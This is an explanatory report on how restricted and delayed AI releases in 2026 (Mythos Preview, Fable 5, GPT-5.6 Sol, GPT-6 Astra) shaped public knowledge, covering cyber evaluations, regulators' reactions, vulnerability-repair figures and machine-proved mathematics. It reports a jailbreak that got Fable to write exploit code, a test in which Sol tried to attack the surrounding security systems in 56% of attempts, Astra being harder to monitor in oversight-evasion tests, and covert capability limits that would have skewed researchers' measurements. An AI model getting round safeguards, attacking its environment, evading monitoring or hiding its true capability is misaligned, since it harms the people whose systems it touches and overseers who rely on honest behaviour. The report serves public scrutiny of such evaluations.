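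The partners had tried the model on their own code, which outsiders mostly can't see. Several also stood to gain from the announcement. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, while CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against the kind of attack Anthropic was warning about. But software companies have reason not to tell customers that their products have many security flaws, so such admissions deserve some weight.

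The best early evidence came from the UK government's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The Institute had early access to the model and had been running the same cyber tests since 2023, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, so it could compare Mythos Preview fairly with older models. On expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. It was also the first model to complete the Institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the Institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model Anthropic then sold.

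The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. The institute could not say whether well-defended systems, which a large bank should have, were at risk.

Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, wrote on 14 April that the tests backed up Anthropic's claims. The trade site UC Today, in *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*, thought they gave a more nuanced picture than the hype. Both readings are fair, because the tests confirmed that the model was better than its predecessors but not that the banking system was in danger. Willison also cited the writer Drew Breunig's observation that the model did better the more the Institute spent on running it. A partner with generous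 free credits could therefore have seen better results from Mythos than a customer on a tight budget.

### Reactions in April and May

The US government responded first. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest US banks to warn them about Mythos and similar models. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), which revealed the meeting on 10 April, reported that they had called it at short notice. Anthropic had been briefing several government agencies privately, so US officials did not have to rely on the published documents.

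Much of the press took Anthropic's account at face value. In a Forbes opinion piece on 8 April, *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, Carvão (2026) called the project a consequential breakthrough.

Other countries followed within days. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on 10 April. By 13 April the Bank of England had put Mythos on the agenda of two industry groups, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026). The next day its governor, Andrew Bailey, told an audience in New York that "Anthropic may have found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", quoted in Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026).

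Bailey said he thought this news had broken "last Friday". Anthropic had announced the model that Tuesday, but Bloomberg reported on the meeting in Washington on Friday. He was speaking loosely, so this may mean nothing, but it's plausible that other central bankers' alarm caught his attention. If so, the number of worried officials was weaker evidence about the model than it seemed, since many of them were responding to the same few briefings and to each other.

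By 17 April, Mythos was dominating discussion at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reports that until just over a week earlier, most policymakers had expected to talk about the Middle East, private credit and government debt.

The same article allows a rough comparison of people with and without access. Heads of large American banks confirmed that they were testing the model, and Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan said it showed "a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed". A senior executive at a European bank, who had not been able to test it, said the matter was obviously serious if Anthropic's claims were true, but that it was too early to know. Some European regulators complained that they were not being kept informed, and the new head of the European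 Banking Authority said his agency was still working out how to respond. Lack of access seems to have left the Europeans less certain than the Americans, but not much less worried. These are only a handful of quotations, though, and Dimon's bank was one of Anthropic's launch partners.

British regulators went on warning about AI while their banks waited for access.

| Date in 2026 | Event in the UK |
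|---|---|
| 22 April | A group convened by the Bank of England declares the financial sector "prepared" |
| 15 May | The Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority issue a joint warning |
| 29 May | Bailey says that British banks still cannot get Mythos to check their systems |

The "prepared" verdict in Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) may have been correct, but the banks reached it without running the model on their own systems. They still lacked access on 29 May, according to Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*. In the joint statement, which the FCA published, the authorities were careful to write about frontier models in general, saying that current ones already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, at greater speed and lower cost. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that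 Anthropic had also agreed, at Bailey's request, to brief the Financial Stability Board, a body of global regulators that he chairs.

None of this led British regulators to propose new rules. *UK banks, sector supervisors eye AI cyber risks amid resistance to regulate* (Gerace, Roux and Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the regulators told firms to strengthen their defences but did not want to regulate AI in finance while the technology was changing so fast.

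American legislators took longer than the regulators. On 13 May, Anthropic demonstrated Mythos live at a closed briefing of the House Homeland Security Committee. According to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*, a committee aide said the briefing let members see the model's abilities first-hand and reinforced the case for giving federal agencies such tools. Anthropic chose what to show, and several of the most relevant members were absent, including the committee's top Democrat and both leaders of its cybersecurity subcommittee. Reportedly, the National Security Agency had the model by then but the agency responsible for civilian cyber defence did not.

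### Early warning or effective marketing

Repairing software is slow, which is the best reason to think Anthropic was right to announce a model it wouldn't sell. Someone has to confirm each flaw, write a repair and persuade users to install it. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone, attackers and defenders would have started using it on the same day. A rival might have released a similar model before anyone was ready if Anthropic had said nothing. Graham expected a rival to release one in six to 18 months.

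People could also act on the warning without using the model. The AI Security Institute advised installing updates promptly, controlling who can log in and keeping good records, which any company can do. By 11 May, Mythos was forcing banks to tighten their defences, according to S&P Global (2026). The banks had begun this work about a month before any related model went on public sale. Ordinary users of free chatbots, by contrast, had first heard of many earlier advances when they could try them. On this view, the access lag gave institutions time to prepare.

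The sceptics' best argument is that nobody outside the preview could watch the model fail. Users post a public chatbot's mistakes within hours of its release, but nearly all the public examples of Mythos at work were successes chosen by Anthropic or its partners. Exclusivity also made the story more exciting, and being invited was flattering. OpenAI's Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, as reported in Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman was criticising a competitor, and OpenAI offered its own GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted testers that same month, but his accusation could still be right.

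The gap between Mythos and the models people could already buy was also smaller than the alarm suggested. Opus 4.6 had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software and could complete half of the Institute's simulated attack. It was available to any customer, but finance ministers had not reacted to it with similar concern.

Given this comparison, officials may have overreacted to Mythos or underreacted to Opus 4.6. The second seems more likely. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the Institute estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026, before Mythos, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Officials could have read about the trend in either month, but they apparently paid attention only after the arrival of a restricted model with a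 dramatic name. Scarcity may therefore have led people to overestimate the importance of Mythos but understand AI as a whole more accurately.

### Which early judgements held

The claim that Mythos Preview was a real advance held up well. In May, the Institute tested a newer version, which completed the simulated attack on a company in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, but that alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold increase.

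Graham's forecast was less accurate. The Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also substantially exceeded the trend by mid-May. GPT-5.5 scored below the newer Mythos, but Anthropic's lead looked more like weeks or a few months than six to 18 months.

#### How many serious flaws there were

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds by October. Outsiders can't check most of these, because partners such as Microsoft repair their own products quietly.

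Outsiders can check more of Anthropic's work on open-source software. By May, Mythos had rated 6,202 of its findings there as high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had examined 1,752 of these and confirmed 90.6% as real flaws, but only 62.4% as high or critical. If the rest were similar, about 3,900 would be as serious as Mythos had rated them. This supports the claim of "thousands" of serious flaws, but Mythos rated flaws as severe too often. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a larger discrepancy in September. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

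Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, got even less out of the reports. He first received five supposedly confirmed flaws found by Mythos, but after hours of checking only one remained, and it was of low severity. In November he reported on 34 later findings from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 19 of them were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor. Stenberg's results come from one project, but he is the kind of witness who was missing in April, a specialist outside the launch who could say when the model was wrong.

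#### How many flaws developers repaired

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity compared 37,966 reported findings with the 217 marked as fixed, about 0.6%, and called this a staggering failure. His numbers are correct but misleading in two ways.

Most of the 37,966 were candidates that Anthropic had not yet sent to anyone. Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 reports by 2 November, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), and maintainers can't be expected to repair flaws they haven't heard of. The 217 also leaves out many repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the two sets of figures and found that Anthropic counted 629 flaws with a published fix, whether or not the maintainer had replied to the report. On that count, developers had repaired about one in eight reported flaws.

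The trend also depends on which count is used. Garrity wrote that fixes had stalled, because the number marked in Anthropic's ledger rose only from 202 to 217 between September and November. Anthropic's wider count rose from 421 to 629 over the same period. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the model, so neither company is a neutral source.

Still, one in eight is a low share seven months after the launch. On 22 May the dashboard showed 97 repairs from 1,596 reports (Openwall, 2026), or about one in 16, so the share had only doubled since then. Finding flaws had become much easier, but checking and repairing them still depended on people, many of them volunteers. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Early coverage focused on how many flaws the model could find, which was a very poor measure of how much safer software would become, at least for open-source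 software.

Garrity also noted that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws he could attribute to Anthropic. He took this as evidence against the "danger narrative", but it could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, as Anthropic had intended.

#### What public release added

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. Rep. Liccardo's office describes Fable as a version of Mythos with additional safeguards to limit its hacking abilities. According to *Behold Mythos!*, developers paid $10 per million input tokens, compared with the $25 Anthropic had set for Mythos Preview once the free credits ran out. Sen. Warner's office (2026) says export controls interrupted access until 30 June.

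Paying users could now see a model closely related to Mythos make mistakes on ordinary work, but they still could not easily test the capabilities that had frightened the banks, because the safeguards were designed to block them. As late as 22 May, Anthropic had written that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for such a release. Either its safeguards improved very quickly or it accepted weaker ones than that statement implied were necessary.

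No noticeable wave of harm to ordinary people followed Fable's release. Epoch AI's polling detected no increase between June and September in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But a poll of individuals could easily miss attacks on companies, which is what financial officials had worried about in April.

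## Delayed releases in mid-2026 and what officials knew before the public

In April, Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview. In June, a US government order forced it to switch off Claude Fable 5, which paying customers had been using for three days. Later that month the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol, and over the summer OpenAI chose to delay its next model, GPT-6 Astra. From June, officials as well as companies had a say in who could use a new model, and some of them had seen far more of it than the public, the press or most members of Congress.

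On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which told agencies to design a voluntary review for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers could give the government such a model up to 30 days before they gave it to other "trusted partners". According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14. The order did not authorise mandatory licences or approvals, but within four weeks the government had stopped one release and narrowed another.

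### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, along with the less restricted Mythos 5 for its Project Glasswing partners. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic included Fable in its paid plans until 22 June, after which subscribers would have to buy usage credits.

Anthropic covertly limited Fable's usefulness for AI research, and researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company dropped the policy within a day of the launch. Under the hidden limits, a researcher who tested Fable on AI research could have measured a weakened model without knowing it.

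The government's order arrived on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The shutdown applied across the usual access tiers, so the Glasswing partners also lost Mythos 5.

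Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company published a fuller account on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every other model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

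If Anthropic was right, the government had taken a model off the market over something anyone could already do with another model. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and officials may have had reasons they did not publish. Independent researchers could not test the disputed technique on Fable while it was offline.

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a fragile truce.

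Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stopped harmless coding requests more often and passed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic told users whenever this happened, so they could tell which model they were judging, unlike many users of GPT-5's router. Paid plans included Fable only until 7 July, and subscribers could use up to half of their weekly limit on it. They therefore had about ten days in total with the model at no extra charge, instead of the two weeks Anthropic had planned.

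### GPT-5.6 Sol

On 24 June, with Fable still offline, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that GPT-5.6 would begin as a limited preview because the federal government had asked for one. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. The company announced the preview on 26 June. The Next Web (2026) called GPT-5.6 the first frontier model an American company had launched under a government-managed access list.

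About 20 partners could use Sol at first, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI described the process as voluntary. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) explained in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company shared customers' names and the government gave feedback. That sounds gentler than Altman's memo, but OpenAI had good reason to agree because its main rival had just lost two models.

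Everyone else had to rely on what OpenAI published. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI called Sol its strongest model and said it matched Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark with about a third of the output. It also said Sol had not produced a complete working attack on Chrome or Firefox in its tests. OpenAI saved a fuller set of results for the general release, so outsiders had less to examine than usual while they could not try the model themselves.

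On 7 July OpenAI began widening the preview worldwide, 9to5Mac reported, and two days later, with the administration's approval, it released Sol publicly, but only to paying users. According to Android Authority, Free and Go accounts got the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra, which performs roughly as well as GPT-5.5.

The two interventions also pushed the releases closer together. Anthropic and OpenAI announced Fable and Sol 17 days apart, but subscribers who had missed the three days Fable was available in June got both models within nine days in July.

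### GPT-6 Astra

Astra was in the news for a month before any subscriber could use it. On 2 August OpenAI published the model's solutions to ten long-running mathematics problems, and on 7 August it disclosed that Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

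OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to offer the model widely but limit its most advanced hacking functions to a group of testers.

Readers got mixed signals about whether Astra was safe. In August, Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they sometimes acted against their intended goals. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* took his comments to include Astra. Two weeks later, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. One test gave models a task and tempted them to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack 56% of the time, and Astra never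 did. OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. These statements are compatible, but someone who read only one of them could have been alarmed or reassured, depending on which one it was.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and he ended the briefing with the line quoted in the headline of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a limited set of organisations could use Astra that day. Simon Willison, who had tested GPT-5 for two weeks before its release, did not have early access to Astra. In *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026), he relayed the price and some benchmark scores, and wrote that he didn't have much to say about the model because he had not tried it.

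Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, announced on 4 September that the rollout had reached Plus subscribers. But they got Astra only in Work and Codex, according to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex*. A Plus subscriber who read that AGI had arrived and then asked a question in ordinary chat was still using Sol. The cheapest premium plan offered Astra in ordinary chat, but capped it at 50 messages a week.

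Altman called the rollout "messy", and OpenAI promised paying users an extra usage reset for every day they waited. Safety was one reason for the wait, but a spokesperson also said that Astra was a very large model and that computing capacity was short. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. In *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, Axios expected both companies to swing between optimism and caution as they tried to please investors and regulators at once.

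### The gaps in days

| Model | First announced or described | Paying subscribers could use it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 9 to 12 June, then from 1 July | None at launch, then 19 days offline |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | 9 July | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 August (mathematics), 3 September (launch) | From 4 September, in Work and Codex | 33 days from the first results, 1 day from the launch |

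These delays are short, even at the current speed of AI progress. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 9% in 13 days, 13% in 19 days and 23% in 33 days. Few people could notice a difference that small in their own work.

The paywall kept far more people from these models than the government did. OpenAI did not offer Sol or Astra in ordinary chat on free accounts, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists only paid plans for the current Fable. People who used free chatbots got Terra on 9 July, and the argument in Washington was about when to release Sol, which they were not going to get anyway.

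The delays affected news coverage more, because the first stories about a model shape how people discuss it. When Sol and Astra first made headlines, few besides the companies and the organisations they had chosen could report on them. Axios observed that early access to Sol had also become a status marker in AI circles. That status may have discouraged people with access from dwelling on the model's faults.

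### What the executive branch could see

The US government was testing unreleased models well before it began to delay their release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this testing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from 5 May, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had just signed new agreements. OpenAI was already working with CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

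Government evaluators see models early, and often in stronger versions than any subscriber will get, because developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed. A subscriber who asks Fable to write an attack on a web browser may learn only what Anthropic's classifiers block, while an evaluator can find out whether the model is able to write one. Even the hacking scores OpenAI published for Astra came from the version offered through Daybreak Blue, its access programme for cyber defenders, not the one ordinary customers use.

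Senior officials also hear from the companies directly. Altman told CNBC that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part in approving Sol, a process he called a "collaborative back and forth". OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic promised to expand the government's early access to its most advanced models, provide staff to work alongside the evaluators, and share its reports on misuse before publishing them.

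Some of what officials learn is secret. CAISI's agreements support testing in classified settings, and the June order calls for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities and set the threshold for special treatment. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross that threshold. Government testing can be more open, as when the UK institute published its main findings on Mythos Preview within about a week of Anthropic's announcement.

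The US government and the UK institute were among those who tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, and the testers together spent thousands of hours on the work. But the Commerce Department didn't act until three days after the release, when it relied on a report from Amazon. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The public record doesn't show whether the officials behind the order were unaware of their own evaluators' findings or knew about them and were still worried.

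CAISI's evaluations also concentrate on national security, so an official who has read all of them may know a great deal about whether a model can attack a power company's network, but no more than a newspaper reader about whether it can do an accountant's job.

### What Congress could use

The June order assigns the testing to executive agencies and gives Congress no role in it. Most legislators have to learn about frontier models from the news, documents and briefings such as Anthropic's Mythos demonstration in May. The House Republican Policy Committee's (2026) one-page explanation of the order accurately describes models that can find unknown flaws and carry out complex cyber operations with minimal human input. But a one-page document can't give readers much sense of how often the models fail.

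Congress has been slow to give its staff even ordinary AI tools. The House banned staff from using Microsoft Copilot in 2024 and adopted it in September 2025, according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). PYMNTS's *US House to Offer Microsoft Copilot to Members and Staffers* reports that up to 6,000 licences were available for a year and that only some people in each office got one.

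In March 2026, the Senate approved Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT for work with Senate data, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. House staff could already use those three and Claude, according to the POPVOX Foundation, cited in The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*.

Approval to use ChatGPT does not guarantee access to its best model, because the name can refer to anything from Luna to Astra. What staff learn about AI also depends on what they use it for. The Committee on House Administration reported in July that staff had begun building AI tools to manage schedules, summarise bills and monitor activity on the House floor. These are useful, but an aide who gets a decent summary of a bill from Copilot has seen little of what worried the Treasury about Mythos. Aides with security clearances are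 the most likely to hear about classified tests, but strict protocols govern their work, and it was unclear in March how the Senate's approvals applied to them.

For much of June, while officials were deciding what to do about Fable and Sol, no subscription included either model, so a senator could not get access by paying $20 a month. Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set by statute. Congress would have to write that statute, and most of its members knew much less about the models than the officials whose powers it would define.

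### The June dispute over who should decide

The disagreement became public in the last week of June, after the government had restricted both companies. David Sacks, who had left his White House post, warned that the administration was departing from its own pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology said, "This is how you crash the U.S. AI market." Most of the people quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* were concerned about competition, investment or China. There was less argument about how delay affects public knowledge, which matters more for this report.

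Supporters of delay argue that it gives people time to prepare. Under the June order, the government and developers choose trusted partners together so that defenders of critical infrastructure can start preparing early. The order also tells the civilian cyber defence agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such tools. If those organisations can repair their systems in time, the public will be much safer in return for waiting a few weeks for a new chatbot. Dan Shipper of Every thought government involvement "super important" as long as it balanced safety with broad access.

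The delay to Sol was a poor example of this. Repairs had gone slowly under Project Glasswing, so about 20 partners could not have repaired much in 13 days. The time was more useful to CAISI and OpenAI's testers, who were still looking for ways around the safeguards. Axios also reported that, in two evaluations, Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity, which would mean that attackers did not have to wait for Sol.

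OpenAI complained that the process "keeps the best tools from users", including cyber defenders. Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who had joined OpenAI by September, objected that the approach had no consistent rules and no firm boundaries on "public transparency".

The objection is especially strong when it comes to checking claims. As with Mythos Preview, nobody outside the preview could observe Sol's failures, and this time the government also had a say in who got access. The quick reversal on Fable's hidden limits suggests how much pressure outsiders can apply once a model is public.

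But ordinary access lets people check only some claims. Within days of Astra's launch, subscribers could give it their own work and decide whether "AGI" was a sensible word for it. They could not measure its hacking ability, because the safeguards blocked it, and few of them could have tested whether it would attack the systems around it. The public depends on evaluators to publish what they find about the dangers that led to the delays, and releasing Sol on 26 June would not have changed that.

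Secrecy about the reviews therefore probably deprived the public of more knowledge than the two or three weeks without a model did. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI startup, warned that companies could game the benchmarks used to regulate them. That is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but a weaker reason to withhold the results or the rules. The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary review, but the government had still not made the details public on 18 August, when OpenAI said it was slowing work on Astra.

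## Unreleased models in 2025 and 2026: mathematical results and staff warnings

Subscribers could use Fable, Sol and Astra within weeks of first reading about them. AI companies also withhold some models from all customers, either for a few months or permanently. Outsiders learn about these models mainly from published work the models produced, such as mathematical proofs, which other people can check, and from employees who describe what they have seen and what worries them. The public got a great deal of both in autumn 2026. Mathematicians argued about the proofs, while politicians reacted much more to the employees' warnings, even though they could check far less of what the employees said.

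### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

On 19 July 2025, Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The model scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. It worked under the contestants' time limit of two sessions of four and a half hours each, without internet access or other tools, and three former medallists marked its proofs for OpenAI. Customers could not use the model, and Wei said OpenAI did not plan to release anything that good at mathematics for several months.

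OpenAI published the proofs, so mathematicians could check them, but it did not disclose how the model had arrived at them. The mathematician Terence Tao, who won a gold medal at the Olympiad as a boy, declined to comment on companies' self-reported results unless they had disclosed their methods in advance. He pointed out that a school team would do far better if it had days instead of hours, or if its leader handed in only the best of the six students' answers and quietly withdrew the team when none was good.

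Still, the Olympiad provided an unusually clear comparison between an unreleased model and public ones. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competition problems, gave the same six problems to models that anyone could use. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13 points, six short of a bronze medal, and OpenAI's o3 scored 7. MathArena let each model make 32 attempts at each problem and pick the best, so a lack of attempts does not explain the public models' lower scores.

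About four months after OpenAI's announcement, anyone with enough hardware could run a model that reached gold level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Google DeepMind announced a gold-medal score two days after OpenAI, for solutions marked by the Olympiad's coordinators. On 1 August it gave its premium subscribers a faster version, which it rated at bronze level. In late November the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its gold-level model.

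OpenAI launched GPT-5 less than three weeks after Wei's announcement, and several publications asked whether progress had stalled. Their journalists could have known that OpenAI had an unreleased model that was much better at mathematics, because the company had said so publicly. Many people evidently gave more weight to the product they could use than to the announcement.

### What the models proved in autumn 2026

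Olympiad problems already have known answers, but in October 2026 OpenAI published answers to questions that nobody had been able to settle, and Anthropic solved an old puzzle in cryptography. None of the models in this table were available to customers when the companies announced the results.

| Date | Result | Model | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2026 | 377 open questions in mathematics | Unnamed OpenAI model | The papers, with computer-checked proofs for roughly half |
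| 16 October | Origin of the seeds behind elliptic-curve standards | Internal version of Claude | The seeds themselves, by recomputing them |
| 26 October | Local smoothing conjecture | Internal OpenAI model | A written proof and a computer-checked one |
| 26 October | Existence of pure quantum Yang–Mills theory | Internal OpenAI model | At first, only what a committee of physicists reported |
| 4 December | Exotic four-dimensional spheres | Unnamed OpenAI model | Six papers and a computer-checked proof of the main result |

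Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the October release as 722 papers, all written by a model that OpenAI intended to release once it judged the model safe. A person had edited only one of them.

An internal OpenAI model proved two mathematical results, according to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了* (2026). The first is the local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. Its proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room one needs to turn a needle, in every dimension. The second result is that pure Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The other half, known as the mass gap, was still open in late November.

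The December result disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Topologists treat two spaces as the same if some one-to-one match between their points is continuous in both directions. Smoothness is a stricter requirement. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) gives the example of *y* = *x*³, which matches the number line to itself continuously in both directions. Its inverse, the cube root, has a vertical tangent at zero, so this match isn't smooth. The number line is still smoothly equivalent to itself because a different match is smooth. OpenAI's model constructed a space that has a continuous match with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, and proved that no match between the two is smooth.

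### What a computer-checked proof establishes

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program verifies that each step follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms. If a proof passes, the formal theorem follows from its definitions, no matter who wrote the proof or how strange it looks. Readers therefore don't need to trust OpenAI or have access to its model.

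But Lean can't check whether the formal theorem means what people think it means. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. If someone carelessly defined "prime" to include all odd numbers, the theorem would be trivial, since every even number is one plus an odd number. Lean would accept a one-line proof of it, even though that wouldn't prove Goldbach's conjecture.

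A similar but far subtler problem arose with Yang–Mills. OpenAI had asked five physicists and mathematicians to review the work, including Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote the official description of the prize problem. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in their 25 November statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. They also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work the construction rests on, which no proof checker would have detected.

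The risk of a mismatch grows with the number of definitions needed. One of the October papers proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that the formal statement of this result takes nine lines and uses the definition of the function in Lean's standard library. That leaves little room for error. Yang–Mills theory needed many more definitions, and experts had to read them.

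The formal proof may also differ from the one in the paper. The lead paper on exotic spheres distinguishes them with an invariant, a quantity that must be the same for any two smoothly equivalent spaces. The invariant comes from Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory. The Lean proof uses another method and covers one sphere. A single counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, but Lean did not check the papers' further result that infinitely many such spheres exist.

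### Cost, failed attempts and human help

Readers can tell very little from a correct proof about how hard it was to produce. OpenAI said the average October result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated would cost $100 to $1,000. In September, OpenAI had spent millions of dollars running 10,000 agents to settle another Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. Someone who read only that AI had solved a famous problem could not have guessed how much it cost.

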